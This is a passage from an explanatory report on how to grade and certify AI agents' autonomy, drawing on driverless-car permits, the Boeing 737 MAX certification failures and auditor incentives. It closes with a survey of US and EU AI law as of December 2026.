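The comparison covered surface streets, but Waymo's worst trouble since then has been on freeways, where it began offering public rides only in November 2025. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that a year later the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and earlier corrections had not stopped this from happening. Another car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

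The ban did not cover Waymo's city service. A gate based on an operational domain should work this way, because millions of safe miles on city streets are weak evidence that a car can handle roadworks on a freeway. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A decision in California therefore changed the service in three other states.

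### What the lighter regimes can show

Carrier Atlas, a trucking trade site, counts at least 26 states that allow testing under less prescriptive rules than California's. Texas and Arizona rely largely on companies' own statements that their vehicles meet the legal requirements. In 2025 Texas added a state authorization that officials can suspend, but companies can get it without completing a sequence of tests like California's.

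Strict rules have delayed some products. Until this year California barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and Sidley notes that autonomous trucking advanced significantly in states such as Texas in the meantime. In 2025 Tesla's robotaxis carried passengers in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee next to it, but in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no driverless permit, an employee sat behind the wheel.

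In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where one killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing cause. A California permit might not have prevented the death, however, because the state would also have let Uber rely on a human driver, who could get distracted, as the last safeguard.

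These cases do not establish that permits make driverless cars safer. Cruise and Waymo met the same permit requirements and had very different records, so much of the difference must come from the companies. Waymo also drives in Arizona and Texas with largely the same technology, so its crash rate can't be attributed to California's permits. Comparing California with those states would not isolate the effect of the permits either, because residents of the other states may benefit from testing that California required.

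There is much better evidence that a permit lets a regulator stop a company quickly. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after the accident, without waiting for a lawsuit, and Cruise lost its permits because it was caught withholding facts. Texas had no comparable permit to suspend at the time, and Cruise itself chose to stop its driverless cars there two days after the DMV acted.

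### The 737 MAX and checks by the maker's own staff

A regulator that issues permits may not have enough engineers to check everything itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of this arrangement. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

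In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two grades below catastrophic. The classification relied on pilots recognizing the problem and correcting it within about four seconds.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering only the nose-down movement. The pilots in the accidents also faced a stall warning and conflicting speed readings, all caused by the same broken sensor. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. With that classification, Boeing could not have let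 MCAS depend on one sensor, because aviation authorities do not accept designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could move the horizontal stabilizer on the aircraft's tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if measurements of both the nose angle and the forces on the aircraft triggered it. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the force measurement. An airline would do much the same if it raised its refund agent's limit from $200 to over $800 and removed the check against the booking record, while still relying on a certificate for the original design.

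The FAA's engineers did not know the details of MCAS. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function. The reviewers thought the agency would probably have examined it more closely if it had understood the design. Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure.

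The FAA was also slow to use the power it had kept. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

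Defenders of delegation can point out that American airlines had one of their safest decades under it, and that no agency could afford to employ all the specialists it would need. Congress accepted this argument in 2020 and kept delegation, but it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which of their employees do the checking.

The private tests behind Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would partly protect against this kind of failure. But if a developer leaves a tool out of its autonomy case, the tests may never cover that tool. And a rule that voids the certificate when changes are made works only if the certifier learns about them.

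### Four possible issuers

Regulators, paid auditors, insurers and large buyers could all grade agents, but they have access to different information and different ways to act on it.

| Issuer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to withdraw a grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand records by law | Often short of AI specialists | Takes no fee from the seller, but faces lobbying and political pressure | Can forbid the use |
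| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Can specialize in agents | The seller pays and can go elsewhere next year | Can cancel the certificate, but the agent keeps running |
| Insurer | Whatever it demands before offering cover | Understands losses, but has few past claims | Loses money on bad risks, but wants premiums | Can cancel the cover |
| Large buyer | Its own logs, but seldom the model itself | Knows the job best | Bears the losses, but wants the savings | Can stop using the agent |

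Auditors are vulnerable to conflicts of interest because of who pays them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helped design a developer's controls and then assesses them. The agreed scope of an audit can also be so narrow that it excludes the main dangers, while customers read the favorable report as a general endorsement. The conflict of interest Desai describes is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from strict entry requirements.

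How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their plants went on to pollute less.

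The same arrangement would suit agents, because a second tester can repeat an evaluation more easily than a reading from a chimney. Suppose an auditor would lose a $200,000 contract by failing a client's agent. If a regulator rechecks one certificate in ten and always recognizes a false one, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to make false certification unprofitable. If it rechecks half of them, the penalty only has to exceed $400,000.

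Auditors have begun to offer certificates for agents. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to the AIUC-1 standard. The technical tests are repeated every quarter, which is frequent for an audit, but a supplier could still replace the model a week after a test.

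A buyer or business partner can set stricter limits than the law does. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, which Texas allowed. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks. But few airlines have that much influence over an AI company, and an airline that wants to cut its refund staff may not look carefully for reasons to keep them.

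Only a regulator can require grades for companies that would rather not have them. It can also prohibit a whole class of uses, as EASA did with the most critical functions in aircraft. But no agency could read a safety case for every agent. California's DMV supervises a few dozen companies, while there may be thousands of agents, many of which change every month. A workable system would have the regulator set the pass marks, issue permits itself for uses that could kill people or cause comparable harm, and leave the rest to auditors. Sellers should not be able to choose their auditors, given the Gujarat results.

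### The law in December 2026

Most current and proposed AI law concerns the companies that build the most capable models. Much less of it covers how far an agent built on those models may act alone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, is a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on September 29. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies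 also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The Accord gives the auditors no deadline to finish their work. Desai adds that it does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, so a company could keep its promise by signing a narrow contract with a friendly firm. Because the audit would examine the company's safeguards, even a rigorous one would not show an airline how much autonomy its refund agent had earned.

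*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what a company needs before it can release one.

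The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarizes the original version, which called for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Under both bills, independent organizations would do the testing.

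The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. Its sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The bill comes closest to regulating autonomy because officials could order developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

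Officials could use that clause to limit agents' autonomy by tying the required oversight to test results, but the bill's sponsors have aimed it at frontier developers, not at the businesses that use their models. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and at the recent pace of releases, several generations of models would come out in that time.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these measures that is binding law, and it covers ordinary uses of AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems in fields that include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August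 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the act is close to the rule *m* ≥ *r*(*h*, *a*). It requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and it calls for makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires a new assessment after a substantial modification unless the maker had planned the change, which resembles the FDA's change control plans. The act has no equivalent of *m*, however. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but no particular error rate, as Levy and Perl complain, and it does not specify what evidence would justify removing an approver.

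Technical standards may fill part of this gap. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish them, and a company that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply. The European Commission will also issue guidelines on risk management. Every member state needs at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems, by August 2, 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A sandbox could support staged approval if officials set thresholds that systems must meet before leaving it.

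A familiar weakness in enforcement is that the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Before release, nobody outside the company has to check how it classified its risks, although authorities can later inspect the system, order it off the market and impose large fines.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | Does evidence limit autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
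| California's driverless car rules | In force | The DMV | Yes, in steps |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors that the companies hire | No; it covers models and company controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent organizations | No; it covers models and documents |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent organizations | No; it gates the release of models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Possibly, through the oversight clause, for frontier developers |
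| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law; they apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | Mostly the maker, with authorities checking afterwards | Partly; oversight must suit the autonomy level, with no stated pass mark |

Refund claims are not on the EU's high-risk list, and the American measures apply to frontier developers. An airline could therefore move its refund agent to L5 without showing anyone how often the agent makes mistakes. A customer who lost money would have to bring a legal claim, as Jake Moffatt did after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.
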